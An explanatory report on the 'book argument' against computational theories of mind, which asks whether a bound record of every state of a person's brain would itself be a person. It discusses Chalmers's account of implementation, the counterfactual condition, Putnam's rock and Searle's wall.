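# Could a book of numbers be a person? An objection to computational theories of mind

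## What the computational theory of mind claims

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is a computing system. This report addresses its strong form, which holds that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, so anything that carries them out has mental states, whatever it is made of. One objection, the book argument, is that if a set of numbers could be a mental state, a stack of books could be a person living a life.

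The idea is older than the computer. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought reasoning was a kind of addition and subtraction. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts represented a firing neuron as 1 and a silent one as 0, and showed that simplified networks of such neurons can perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini follow the idea from there into the psychology and philosophy of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) describes it as contentious but still the main paradigm in cognitive science today.

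### Functionalism and multiple realizability

The computational theory rests on a wider view, functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays, meaning its causes, its effects and its links to other states. Pain, for example, usually results from damage to the body and leads to wincing and a wish that it would stop. For a functionalist, whatever plays that role in a creature is pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to a mousetrap, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as one, with or without a spring. The doctrine has roots in Aristotle's conception of the soul, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), but it found wide support only in the last third of the twentieth century.

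Functionalists apply this to both occurrent and standing mental states. An occurrent state, such as a pain, is going on now. A standing state, such as a belief, can persist while the person feels nothing, as in dreamless sleep.

Much of functionalism's appeal came from problems with rival theories. Behaviourists held that a mental state is a disposition to behave in a certain way. But a thirsty person will reach for a glass only if they also believe it has water in it and are not fasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes pairing each mental state with its own behaviour as hopeless, because behaviour nearly always results from several states acting together. Functionalists avoid this problem by defining mental states partly in terms of one another.

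Identity theorists held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Pain, for example, might be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against them in 1967 that physically very different creatures could share a mental state, a possibility called multiple realizability. If a Martian with a silicon brain can be in pain, then pain cannot simply be something that happens in human nerve fibres.

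Computation allows more physical variation than multiple realizability requires. Both biological and artificial pumps could keep a person's blood moving, but every one of them has to pump blood. Colombo and Piccinini use this case to show that a function can be multiply realizable while the material it works on stays fixed. In a computation, that material can vary too. Voltages or cogs will do, provided that they have enough distinguishable states and change from one to another by the right rule. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a historical example. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century general-purpose computer, to run on wheels and cards. Turing concluded that because all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, the use of electricity in both modern computers and nervous systems is a superficial similarity.

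Some philosophers doubt that mental states actually occur in different materials. Colombo notes that their doubts would also apply to the computational theory, which entails that this is possible.

Putnam held both functionalism and the computational theory, and many people since have treated them as one doctrine, but neither implies the other. The roles that define mental states might not be computational. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also pointed out that one can take mental processes to be computations without taking mental states to be functional states. The combination of the two views is called computational functionalism, and its slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess consciousness in AI systems, describes it as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted.

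### A machine with three states

A very small machine is enough to fix what "computation" means. At any moment it is in one of three states, 0, 1 or 2. A state is the machine's whole present condition, so far as that bears on what it does next. At each step it receives an input from outside, either 0 or 1. A rule then settles the next state:

next state = (state + input) mod 3

Here "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, so 2 + 1 takes the machine back to 0. With three states and two inputs, the rule covers six cases.

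| Present state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the machine starts in state 0 and receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, it moves to state 1, moves to 2, stays at 2 and returns to 0. Its record is the list of states it passed through: 0, 1, 2, 2, 0. Someone who knows the rule can recover the inputs from the record by subtracting each number from the next. But the record contains only these five numbers, and nothing in it produces one from another.

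Turing described nearly the same device, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless somebody stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. If we remove the lamp and count a free wheel as input 1 and a stopped wheel as input 0, the wheel behaves exactly as the table requires. A person who follows the table by moving a coin around three saucers does too.

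Neither the wheel nor the coin is the three-state machine itself, which is a piece of mathematics. Computational models are abstract, as *Computational Implementation* (2016) puts it, and have no location in space or time. Implementation is the relation between a physical thing and the computation it carries out. The philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential definition of it. For Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. For a machine like this one, which has no outputs to worry about, the definition comes to this:

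- There is a mapping *f* that pairs the system's physical states with the machine's states, and its physical inputs with the machine's inputs.
- Take any case of the rule, in which state *S* with input *I* leads to state *S′*. If the system is in a physical state that *f* pairs with *S*, and receives an input that *f* pairs with *I*, this reliably causes it to enter a physical state that *f* pairs with *S′*.

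The wheel meets the definition. Its three positions stand for 0, 1 and 2, the lever supplies the input, and all six cases hold because of how the parts push on one another.

Now suppose that a clockmaker builds a drum with five positions and paints on them, in order, 0, 1, 2, 2, 0. The drum has a lever that connects to nothing. Once wound, the clockwork turns the drum through its five positions and stops. If someone works the lever in the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, the clockwork leaves the record 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, the same as the wheel's. It leaves the same record if nobody touches the lever.

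The run used only four of the six cases in the table. The wheel and the clockwork would behave differently in the other two. If the first input had been 0, for example, the wheel would have stayed at 0 while the drum went on to 1. Chalmers's definition covers every case of the rule, so the clockwork does not implement the three-state machine. On his account every physical system implements something, and the clockwork implements a simpler machine that has no input and goes through five states in a fixed order, in four steps. The dispute over the counterfactual condition is about whether a theory of implementation should cover what would have happened with other inputs as well as what actually happened.

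Under the loosest definition that Colombo and Piccinini discuss, a system performs a computation if some mapping exists from its physical structure to the computation's formal structure. Putnam argued in 1988 that such mappings are too easy to find, and that by this standard even a rock implements every computation that has no inputs or outputs. Some philosophers therefore also require the system's states to stand for something. Others require the system to be a mechanism whose function is to compute, as a heart's function is to pump.

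In a larger machine the state is a list of numbers, one for each part of the machine, and Chalmers requires that each number correspond to its own part of the physical system. A list of 1,000 entries with ten possible values each allows 10^1000 states, and the rule has to specify what follows each of them. Turing calculated that a human clerk working on 100 sheets of paper, with 50 lines to a sheet and 30 digits to a line, would have 10^150,000 possible states. If the brain computes, its state is presumably a much longer list, though the entries may not be digits. Colombo and Piccinini point out that the exact place of a single spike in a neuron's signal makes little difference, whereas changing one digit in a computer's string can completely change the result. The rate or timing of the spikes seems to be what matters.

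### Why people think that the mind computes

One reason is that computation shows how a physical process could respect the meanings of thoughts. Someone who believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, and that methane is a greenhouse gas, should conclude that methane causes global warming. It is hard to see how a physical process could draw such conclusions, since chemical reactions do not depend on what anything means. But a machine can follow a rule based only on the shapes of symbols, such as writing "M causes W" when given "every G causes W" and "M is a G". Following the rule requires no knowledge of gases, yet it never leads from true sentences to a false one. Colombo and Piccinini add that no other known causal process can handle representations in a way that fits their meanings.

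Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, list further attractions of the theory. Computations break down into steps so simple that a machine can perform each one. They include deduction, induction and decision making as well as arithmetic. They also give psychology its own level of explanation, distinct from neurophysiology and from descriptions of behaviour.

Computational models have also had considerable empirical success. Neuroscientists have built models of how people see depth, colour and motion and how they locate a sound, and have tested them against neural and behavioural data. The argument from this success is that computation is the best available explanation, but Colombo and Piccinini say that such arguments seldom aim to show that *everything* about the mind is computational.

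### Simulating a brain, thinking, and having experiences

People who call the brain a computer may mean different things. The most modest claim is that a computer could simulate a brain, meaning that a program could calculate the brain's later states from its present state and inputs. Turing observed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between separate states, given a table of how that machine changes state. Someone could accept that this is also true of brains without concluding anything about minds, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) likewise holds that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

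A bolder claim is that thinking is computing. On this view, when a person adds up a bill or recognizes a face, the brain is literally computing, in whatever way brains do. The claim doesn't require a brain to be built like a laptop or to run a stored program. Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, gives the example of a single AND gate, which computes without software. He defends the view that cognition literally involves computation and can't occur without it, but he grants that it may take more than computation. Similarly, the weaker versions of the theory that Colombo and Piccinini describe cover perception, thinking and the control of movement, but allow that consciousness may not be wholly computational.

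A stronger claim, which Chalmers calls the thesis of computational sufficiency, is that there are computations such that any system that implements one of them has a mind. Computation is not enough for digestion, he points out, because a desktop computer that implements the same computation as a working stomach digests nothing. Chalmers goes on to argue that systems that implement the same mind-producing computation would also share many specific mental properties. Extended to experience, the thesis implies that if a brain with a toothache is implementing the right computation, anything else that implements it feels the ache too.

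Colombo and Piccinini discuss a thought experiment from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, a few at a time, with microchips that compute the same thing. Anyone who guesses that the person would go on having experiences has some reason to think that an artificial system with the right structure could have them too, and can think so without holding that an experience is itself a computation. Other philosophers find it conceivable that a computational duplicate of a person would feel nothing.

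The book argument is aimed only at people who hold that the right computation is enough for an experience, and who also grant that every state of a computation can be written down as numbers. Harnad can allow that a shelf of books might hold a complete simulation of somebody's brain, and Miłkowski can answer that a mind may need more than computation.

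## The argument from numbers to a book to a person

Suppose that a woman called Anna has a brain that carries out a computation, and that somebody writes down every state it passes through between her birth and her death. The result is a record, like the list 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 for the three-state machine but vastly longer. Printed and bound, it makes a stack of books. The book argument goes from the computational theory of mind to the claim that this stack is a person living a life, and it takes four premises:

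- P1: Passing through the right computational states is enough for having mental states.
- P2: Each of those states is fully given by a set of numbers.
- P3: The material that carries the numbers makes no difference.
- P4: It makes no difference whether something produces each set of numbers from the one before, or the sets merely stand side by side.

Conclusion: a stack of books that holds the numbers for every moment of a life is a person living that life.

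The conclusion follows from the premises. By P1, anything that passes through Anna's computational states has her mental states. By P2, passing through those states means having the right numbers in the right order. Under P3, the numbers can be ink on paper, and under P4, they can sit on a shelf with nothing turning one set into the next. The stack would therefore have Anna's mental life, and something with a whole human mental life is presumably a person.

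The phrase "fully given" in P2 could mean only that the numbers describe a state completely, as latitude and longitude describe where a ship is. The books would then contain a complete description of Anna, which is no more troubling than a very long biography. The conclusion follows only if P2 means that whatever carries the numbers is thereby in the state.

The other phrase, "passing through", can be read in two ways. On Chalmers's definition of implementation, a system has to make the right transitions and must also be such that it would have made the right ones with other inputs. If "passing through" means this, many computationalists accept P1, but P4 is false because books make no transitions. If the phrase means only that the states occur in the right order, P4 is easier to believe, but P1 goes well beyond what Chalmers and others have defended.

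P4 also removes causation between the states and succession in time in a single step. The clockwork drum with 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 painted on it lacks only the causation that the three-state machine's rule requires, since its positions still come round one after another. A book lacks succession too. Someone could therefore believe that a giant drum of that kind has experiences and still doubt that a shelf of books does.

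### Where P4 comes from

All the premises except P4 have obvious sources. P1 loosely states the thesis that computation is sufficient for a mind, P2 is at least natural for anyone who thinks of the brain as something like a digital machine, and P3 comes from multiple realizability. The book argument has no standard first statement to consult for a defence of P4, and the most similar arguments involve a tape and a disk.

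*The conscious tape*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer whom commenters call Phil, starts from a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Phil, who considers himself a computationalist about consciousness, thinks he has two options. One is that consciousness is the output of a computation. In that case, it shouldn't matter how the machine arrives at the output, or whether the output appears bit by bit or all together. The machine could write it on a tape, and then the tape, or the information on it, would be conscious. Phil argues that computationalists can't avoid this by saying the output was conscious only while it was moving, because they already treat two outputs as equivalent when an observer could translate each into the other, even if one is in neurons and the other in Tinkertoys. He doubts that going from a moving form to a still one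 is a bigger change than that.

His other option is that consciousness is the computing itself. He finds this more satisfying but thinks it gives up on computationalism, because a computational analysis never treats two algorithms with the same output as having different effects. He ends the post unable to resolve the problem.

I think a computationalist can get him unstuck, and the way out doesn't require anything exotic.

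In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system computes from how it computes it. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, put a list in the same order by different steps. According to Campero and colleagues, someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the steps may be refining computational functionalism rather than rejecting it. A computationalist can therefore take Phil's second option and deny P4.

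In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes asking a class at Dartmouth to imagine that their brains had become software, running on a computer along with their surroundings. Most of them thought nothing fundamental would have changed. Lanier then supposes that the computer saves a record of everything that happens to them on the same disk as the program, and that someone takes the disk out. He asks whether the people on it are still having experiences. The disk holds all the information, and Lanier argues that running the program again would add nothing new and that copying the disk would perform the same function.

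In a footnote he remarks that this is where his opponents suddenly renounce functionalism. But they don't have to renounce it to deny that a disk in a drawer is in pain. Functionalists should deny this, because the disk's entry for a stubbed toe does not cause its entry for a wince.

### From a running program to a single number

One reader of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* starts with a computer simulation of his own brain and, through a series of small changes, arrives at handwritten pages. He assumes that the simulation is conscious. At each step of the program, the contents of the computer's memory amount to one very long number, so ten minutes of simulated life are a sequence of such numbers. If the program runs at half speed, twenty minutes pass in the room, but the simulated man still experiences ten.

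Next he replaces the program with a much simpler one that reads the saved numbers from a disk and loads them into memory in order. He regards this as functionally identical, since the simulated man can't tell whether a number came from the processor or the disk. Then he imagines copying the numbers onto paper by hand. If there is nothing magical about transistors, it seems the paper should be conscious too. He also wonders whether it matters how good his handwriting is.

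P1 to P4 stop here, but he continues. Suppose he writes down only the first number. In a deterministic world the rules fix all the others, so perhaps that number alone, with or without the rules beside it, is enough for an entire life. And if numbers exist whether or not anybody writes them down, perhaps the paper is unnecessary too.

He accepts this result, though he expects most people to treat the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it. He concludes that the universe is a timeless mathematical structure and that conscious beings exist within it without anyone having to run a simulation.

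The weakest step in the argument is the change from the program to the playback. The simulated man's inability to tell the difference proves little, because if the playback produces no experience, nobody is there to notice a difference. The two set-ups also differ functionally. If a fault altered one number in memory halfway through, the original program would carry the error into everything that followed, whereas the playback program would overwrite it with the next number on the disk.

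The move to a single number needs separate support, because P4 concerns numbers that stand side by side and here the later ones are missing. A commenter on *The conscious tape* raised a similar problem by asking whether it would be enough to leave a machine switched off and count upwards, since the Nth state of a machine without inputs can be written as its first state plus the number N. Another commenter suggested replacing the machine with a comatose patient, whom nobody would declare well just because a stopwatch was running.

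### One page or a whole life

In a shorter version of the argument, a single page containing the numbers for one moment is a single mental state. This version looks simpler because it doesn't need P4. With only one set of numbers, there is nothing to produce and no order to keep.

The single-page version needs a stronger P1, one on which *being in* the right state at an instant is enough for a mental state. Carrying out a computation takes more than one state, so this version is an objection to a view that few computationalists hold.

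It is especially doubtful for occurrent states such as pains. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks the concept of a conscious experience very plausibly includes its being an event, something that happens at a particular time. A page of numbers is an object, and nothing need be happening to it. He also lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, though he argues that nobody knows which of them are. One is that every experience feels spread over a short interval, from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. If an experience must last that long, a page that covers one thousandth of a second covers too little time to contain one.

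For a functionalist, even a standing state such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is in France counts as a belief because of what it would do. Anna has this belief at every instant of the night because, if somebody woke her and asked where Paris was, she would say France. The single page would not answer any question, so it does not meet this standard for belief.

The whole-life version at least has enough pages to cover an experience that lasts half a second, but we still need to explain what makes them the pages of one life. Each state of Anna's brain helps cause the next, while only the binding and the page numbers keep the pages in the stack in order. A commenter on *The conscious tape* thought that time was already inside the tape and that people looking at it from outside had no reason to expect movement. That reply is coherent, but it assumes that an order of pages can be a passage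 of time rather than just represent one.

### How big the stack would be

Any estimate depends on what the books have to record. The following figures assume that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, that one byte (a number from 0 to 255) can record each neuron's state, and that 1,000 readings a second are enough to track changes in that state. They also assume that a book holds a million printed characters, each recording one byte, which would take an alphabet of 256 characters.

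One reading of the whole brain then takes 86 billion characters, or 86,000 books. The "single page" of the shorter version is really a fair-sized library. One second takes 1,000 readings and fills 86 million books. There are about 2.5 billion seconds in 80 years, so the whole life takes

86 million × 2.5 billion ≈ 2 × 10^17 books.

If each book is 3 centimetres thick, the stack is about two-thirds of a light-year high.

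The least secure assumption is that the states of the neurons are enough. Synapses, the connections between neurons, differ in strength, and those strengths help determine what the brain does next. The table adds one byte for each synapse, using a deliberately low figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron.

| What the books record | Books per second of life | Books for 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 1,000 times a second | 86 million | 2 × 10^17 |
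| The same, plus synapses once a second | 172 million | 4 × 10^17 |
| The same, plus synapses 1,000 times a second | 86 billion | 2 × 10^20 |

The size of the stack therefore depends heavily on how often the synapses need recording. Reading them once a second only doubles it, but reading them as often as the neurons are read multiplies it by about a thousand. If the chemistry inside each cell matters too, even the largest figure is too small. These differences don't affect the argument's validity, because it requires only that the number of books be finite.

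### How much the absurdity is worth

A valid argument with an absurd conclusion must have a false premise, but we can't tell from that alone which one. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose someone gives the conclusion a 1% chance of being true and is 95% sure of each of P2, P3 and P4. Then they can't consistently give P1 more than 16%, which is the 1% plus the 5% of doubt about each of the other three. For this person, the book argument is a serious objection to the computational theory. But if they are only 30% sure of P4, the limit on P1 rises to 81%, and the argument gives them little reason to doubt the theory.

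All this assumes that we should give the conclusion a probability of about 1%. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan describes the intuition that nothing written in a book would convince us that the book was conscious. A diary may be full of thoughts and feelings, and *War and Peace* expresses more complicated ones than any mouse does, yet people think the mouse has a mind and the novel doesn't. Caplan extends the point to books that respond to their readers' choices, such as Choose Your Own Adventure stories.

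His examples show that words about feelings are poor evidence that the thing carrying the words has feelings. The book argument requires something a little different, because Anna's books contain only numbers. The reason for thinking them conscious was that they match her brain, state for state, not anything written in them.

Several of Caplan's commenters objected that people think books aren't conscious because books can't hold a conversation. That explains part of the intuition, but silence alone doesn't persuade people that a thing has no mind. Caplan mentions a monk who has taken a vow of silence. Everyone still believes the monk is conscious, though he, unlike a book, could break his silence.

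The intuition may also be unreliable because it may depend on what people happen to picture. One commenter on *The conscious tape* at first thought it was wrong to call a tape conscious, then realized he had been imagining a tape that held only a final answer, such as a chess computer's move. He was comfortable calling a tape conscious if it held the full history of the computation. Another commenter replied that a complete trace of a program is still not the program. People who picture Anna's life as a shelf of ordinary books are also picturing something far too small, though it isn't clear why a larger number of books would be more likely to be a person.

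A brain described part by part doesn't sound conscious either. An Econlib commenter arguing against conscious simulations admitted that nothing like a sensation can be found anywhere in the brain. If a list of firing cells would make Anna herself seem mindless, the fact that a list of numbers seems mindless is weaker evidence than it first appears.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) goes further and sets aside the common-sense view that people have minds and rocks don't. He points out that foreign speech sounds like gibberish until you learn the language, and that an encrypted message looks meaningless without the key. In his view, a book describing the action gives a view of a mind as much as a brain does. The comparison shows that people can miss meaning that is really there, but not that they are missing a mind. Someone who learned to read Anna's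 books would discover that she had a toothache in March, but this wouldn't show that the books had a toothache.

Schwitzgebel warns against calling it obvious that AI systems can't soon be conscious, because too many leading experts take the possibility seriously. In a 2024 survey he cites, 25% of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years. This sort of argument is much weaker for books. Moravec and a few others would accept that a book could be conscious, but the commenters who defended conscious machines against Caplan treated the idea as a misunderstanding of their view.

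So the feeling of absurdity alone deserves only moderate weight. It deserves more when a reason supports it, and the best available reason is that experiences are events, while a closed book is not. That reason counts directly against P4, but it doesn't show that a working computer, in which events certainly happen, could not have a mind.

### Which premise to give up

Denying P4 raises its own problem. Those who deny it usually adopt the counterfactual condition, so that what a system would have done with other inputs matters too. Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have argued that this is hard to reconcile with the natural thought that what a person experiences depends on the physical activity that actually takes place. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Colin Klein's attempt to rescue computational theories from this difficulty fails.

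Others object to an earlier step of the argument. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, which means rejecting both P1 and P3. Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to digital consciousness. One is that consciousness requires analog processing, which uses continuously varying quantities. Writing such a quantity exactly can take infinitely many digits, so someone who holds this view can deny that any finite book fully records the state of a mind. Another objection is that physical time constrains conscious experience, which is a reason to doubt that books on a shelf could be conscious, since no time-ordered process takes place there.

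| Position | Premise rejected | What follows for the books |
|---|---|---|
| A record is not a computation | P4 | They list the states of a computation that nothing is carrying out |
| The data are enough | None | The conclusion is true, however strange it seems |
| A representation of a mental state is not one | P2, in the strong sense that the argument requires | They describe Anna's pains, and nothing in them hurts |
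| Only living beings have minds | P1 and P3 | They have no mental states, and neither does a computer that isn't alive |
| A mind takes more than computation | P1 | Even a perfect match with Anna's computation would not be enough |
| Consciousness requires continuous quantities | P2 | Their finite strings of digits leave something out |
| Experience depends on physical timing | P4 | Pages that merely stand side by side lack the timing |

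## The reply that a record is not a computation

The main computationalist answer to the book argument is that P4 is false. The books do not implement Anna's computation, because the ink on one page has no effect on the next page. Suppose a misprint changed one number on page 40. Page 41 and every later page would stay the same. But if something had changed the neuron that number describes in Anna's brain at that moment, her next state would have been different, and perhaps her later states too.

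A stack of books does implement something in a trivial sense. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that every system implements a machine with only one state. But a stack of blank paper implements that machine too, so the printed numbers add nothing.

### Why the states that never occur matter

Requiring that each state actually help to cause the next is enough to rule out the book. The counterfactual condition also requires that the system would have gone into the right other states if its input or state had been different. Each position of the clockwork drum reliably leads to the next, but the drum fails this condition because it would have gone to 1 even if the first input had been 0.

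A record doesn't determine what would have happened with other inputs. The machine that produced the record 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 never received input 0 in state 0 or state 1. Each of those cases could lead to any of three states, so nine different machines could have produced the same record from the same inputs, and the record gives no reason to favour the mod 3 machine over the other eight.

Computationalists have a good reason for the condition even without the book argument, and it has nothing to do with minds. Imagine a pocket calculator that shows 12 whatever keys you press. If you enter 3 × 4, it shows the right answer, but it isn't multiplying.

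Chalmers states the requirement in terms of laws. If one state is meant to lead to another, the system must go into the second however it came to be in the first. It isn't enough that the second happened to follow the first once. He allows for extraordinary interference from outside, so a laptop still computes even though a stray cosmic ray could disrupt it.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Without such a condition, the computational theory faces a stranger result than a conscious book. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that takes no input. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, such as a rock, and a finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states.

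The proof assumes that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues that radiation and gravity from some natural clock, such as the sun, always make it slightly different from one moment to the next. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through a range of total states *s*1 in the first minute, a range *s*2 in the second, and so on. These ranges never overlap.

Putnam then chose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He counted the rock as in A whenever it was in *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7, and as in B whenever it was in *s*2, *s*4 or *s*6. The table adds a second automaton, which cycles through three states, P, Q and R, to show that the choice of automaton matters little.

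| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Alternating machine | Machine that goes round P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | *s*2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | *s*3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | *s*4 | B | P |
| 12:04 | *s*5 | A | Q |
| 12:05 | *s*6 | B | R |
| 12:06 | *s*7 | A | P |

With enough intervals, the same method would match a rock's states over eighty years to the sequence of states in Anna's brain. If passing through the right states is sufficient for a mind, every rock has her toothaches. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

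John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, though with less detail. He said the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He argued that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program a brain runs. Searle concluded that computation isn't an intrinsic feature of physical things and depends on how an observer describes them.

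Putnam's proof would apply to Anna's books too, since paper ages and the room warms and cools. But the mapping would use those changes and ignore the printed numbers, so a shelf of empty notebooks would also have her mental life. Even if Putnam were right, his proof would not support the book argument's idea that the books have her mental life because the right numbers are written in them.

An obvious objection to the table is that "*s*1 or *s*3 or *s*5 or *s*7" isn't a natural state of a rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that anyone can draw a suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states.

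### How Chalmers answers them

Chalmers first argues that the transitions the rock actually makes depend on its surroundings. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that appears nowhere in the table. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute, together with the laws of nature, determines its state in the next. But his argument also uses the conditions around the rock during the next minute, which a prediction made in the first minute couldn't use.

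The table also leaves out transitions that never come up. Suppose the alternating machine also has states C and D, with a rule that C leads to D. The table gives no state of the rock that would count as C, let alone one that would lead to D. Putnam's rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states that a machine goes through on one run. Many different machines can share a trace, as the nine machines behind 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 do.

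Chalmers himself shows that a defender of Putnam can repair both faults quite easily. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, perhaps because of radioactive decay. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put, such as a scratch on the surface. We can write the rock's state as a pair, with the clock reading first and the dial setting second. During the actual run the dial stays at 1, so (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on can count as A, B, A. The pairs with the dial at 2 can stand for the states that the run never reaches, so (1, 2) can count as C and (2, 2) as D. Had the dial been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D. If the clock never runs out of states, this method can cover every transition of any inputless automaton.

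So Putnam's result holds in a slightly weaker form for simple inputless automata. Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong sort of machine to describe a mind. An inputless automaton can only follow a fixed path until it repeats, whereas a person would have acted differently if the day had gone differently. He remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does but would not be a cognitive system.

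This may seem to exclude people who receive almost no input, such as someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. Chalmers replies that such a person's brain would still change in complicated ways if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. The input can come from just outside the relevant part of the brain.

### Matching the parts

Adding inputs rules out the clock, which goes to the same next state whatever the input is. But it doesn't rule out a device that only lists its inputs. For example, a pen could print each 0 or 1 on a paper strip as it arrives. We can count the strip as being in state 0, 1 or 2 according to the remainder when the number of 1s on it is divided by 3. A new 0 leaves the remainder unchanged, and a new 1 raises it by one, or returns it from 2 to 0. All six cases of the three-state machine therefore hold, including those the actual run never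 used, even though the device never calculates a remainder.

Chalmers gives a more troubling example. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a list of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. By the same reasoning, any two people who behave alike would have the same mental life if both carried a video camera and a dial in their pockets. Functionalism would then differ little from behaviourism, which most functionalists wanted to escape.

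His solution is to require that each number in a machine's state have its own region of the physical system. He calls a machine described this way a combinatorial state automaton.

A machine with two numbers, each 0 or 1, shows why this is demanding. At each step, the first number takes the old value of the second. The second becomes 1 if the two old values were different and 0 if they were the same. Starting from (0, 1), the machine goes to (1, 1), then to (1, 0), and back to (0, 1).

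Now let the left half of a rock stand for the first number and the right half for the second. We can still label their states minute by minute so that they follow the sequence. But suppose the left half had been in its first-minute state while the right half was in its third-minute state, both of which we labeled 0. Under the rule, (0, 0) stays at (0, 0), but nothing about the rock ensures that its halves would next be in states labeled 0. A brain with billions of neurons has an enormous number of such combinations, and a physical system that implements the brain's computation has to follow the rule for all of them.

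Searle's wall doesn't implement WordStar, for the same reason. Its molecules might match one run of the program under some contrived description, but they wouldn't have changed in the right way if they had started in a different state. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several computations and that an observer can choose which of them to talk about, but it doesn't follow that the observer can choose which computations the object implements.

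Anna's books have a separate patch of ink for every neuron at every reading, but there is no transition from one set of numbers to the next. The rock changes all the time but has no parts that correspond to Anna's neurons. Chalmers's definition requires both corresponding parts and transitions, so it excludes the books and the rock without a special clause for either.

### What critics think is left

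The part-matching requirement still lets in some systems it shouldn't. For example, a machine could have three parts, each storing a complete copy of the previous state of all three. Each part would then contain enough information for somebody to label it as anything the rule requires. Such a machine triples in size at every step, and Chalmers calculates that after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. With as many parts as a brain, it would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain time.

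No machine like that will ever exist, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation even in theory. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, or requiring the parts to be causally relevant to what happens, and leaves the details for later work. He also worries that his definition may be too strict, because it could exclude ordinary computers. Those with virtual memory move values between physical locations as space becomes free, so a single number doesn't always have its own region.

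Shagrir makes a different criticism in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. He argues that one system can implement several automata at once, and that this is a problem for the thesis of computational sufficiency if each automaton would be sufficient for a different mind. Chalmers disagrees that this is a problem. In his view, a powerful computer running two AI programs could support two minds, and we could say that a mind belongs to a system together with a particular computation. How serious the problem is depends on how often one system would support several minds. Two programs on one computer seem harmless, but most of us would be surprised to learn that our own brains supported a second person.

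In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes the most direct attack on the counterfactual condition. He gives up Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton, and defends the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton as it runs a program. Chalmers could accept something close to this, because his complaint was that a trace isn't enough. Bishop and Chalmers disagree over whether the unused transitions can affect what somebody feels. Maudlin argued in 1989 that they can't, and Chalmers acknowledged that the argument needed a full treatment.

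Even if Bishop and Maudlin are right, P4 doesn't follow. A computationalist could drop the counterfactual condition and still require each state to cause the next. The pages of a book don't do this, so the book would still be mindless. But the states of a rock do affect one another, so without the condition it would be much harder to say why a rock is mindless.

### Is the mapping doing the work?

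Some people try to answer the rock argument without relying on counterfactuals. In the forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, David Manheim notes that the consecutive whole numbers could "implement" any computation by Putnam's method, since step *N* can be paired with the number *N*. But nobody could write out the pairing without first working through the computation somewhere else. Manheim concludes that the computing happens where someone constructs the mapping, and that the rock contributes nothing.

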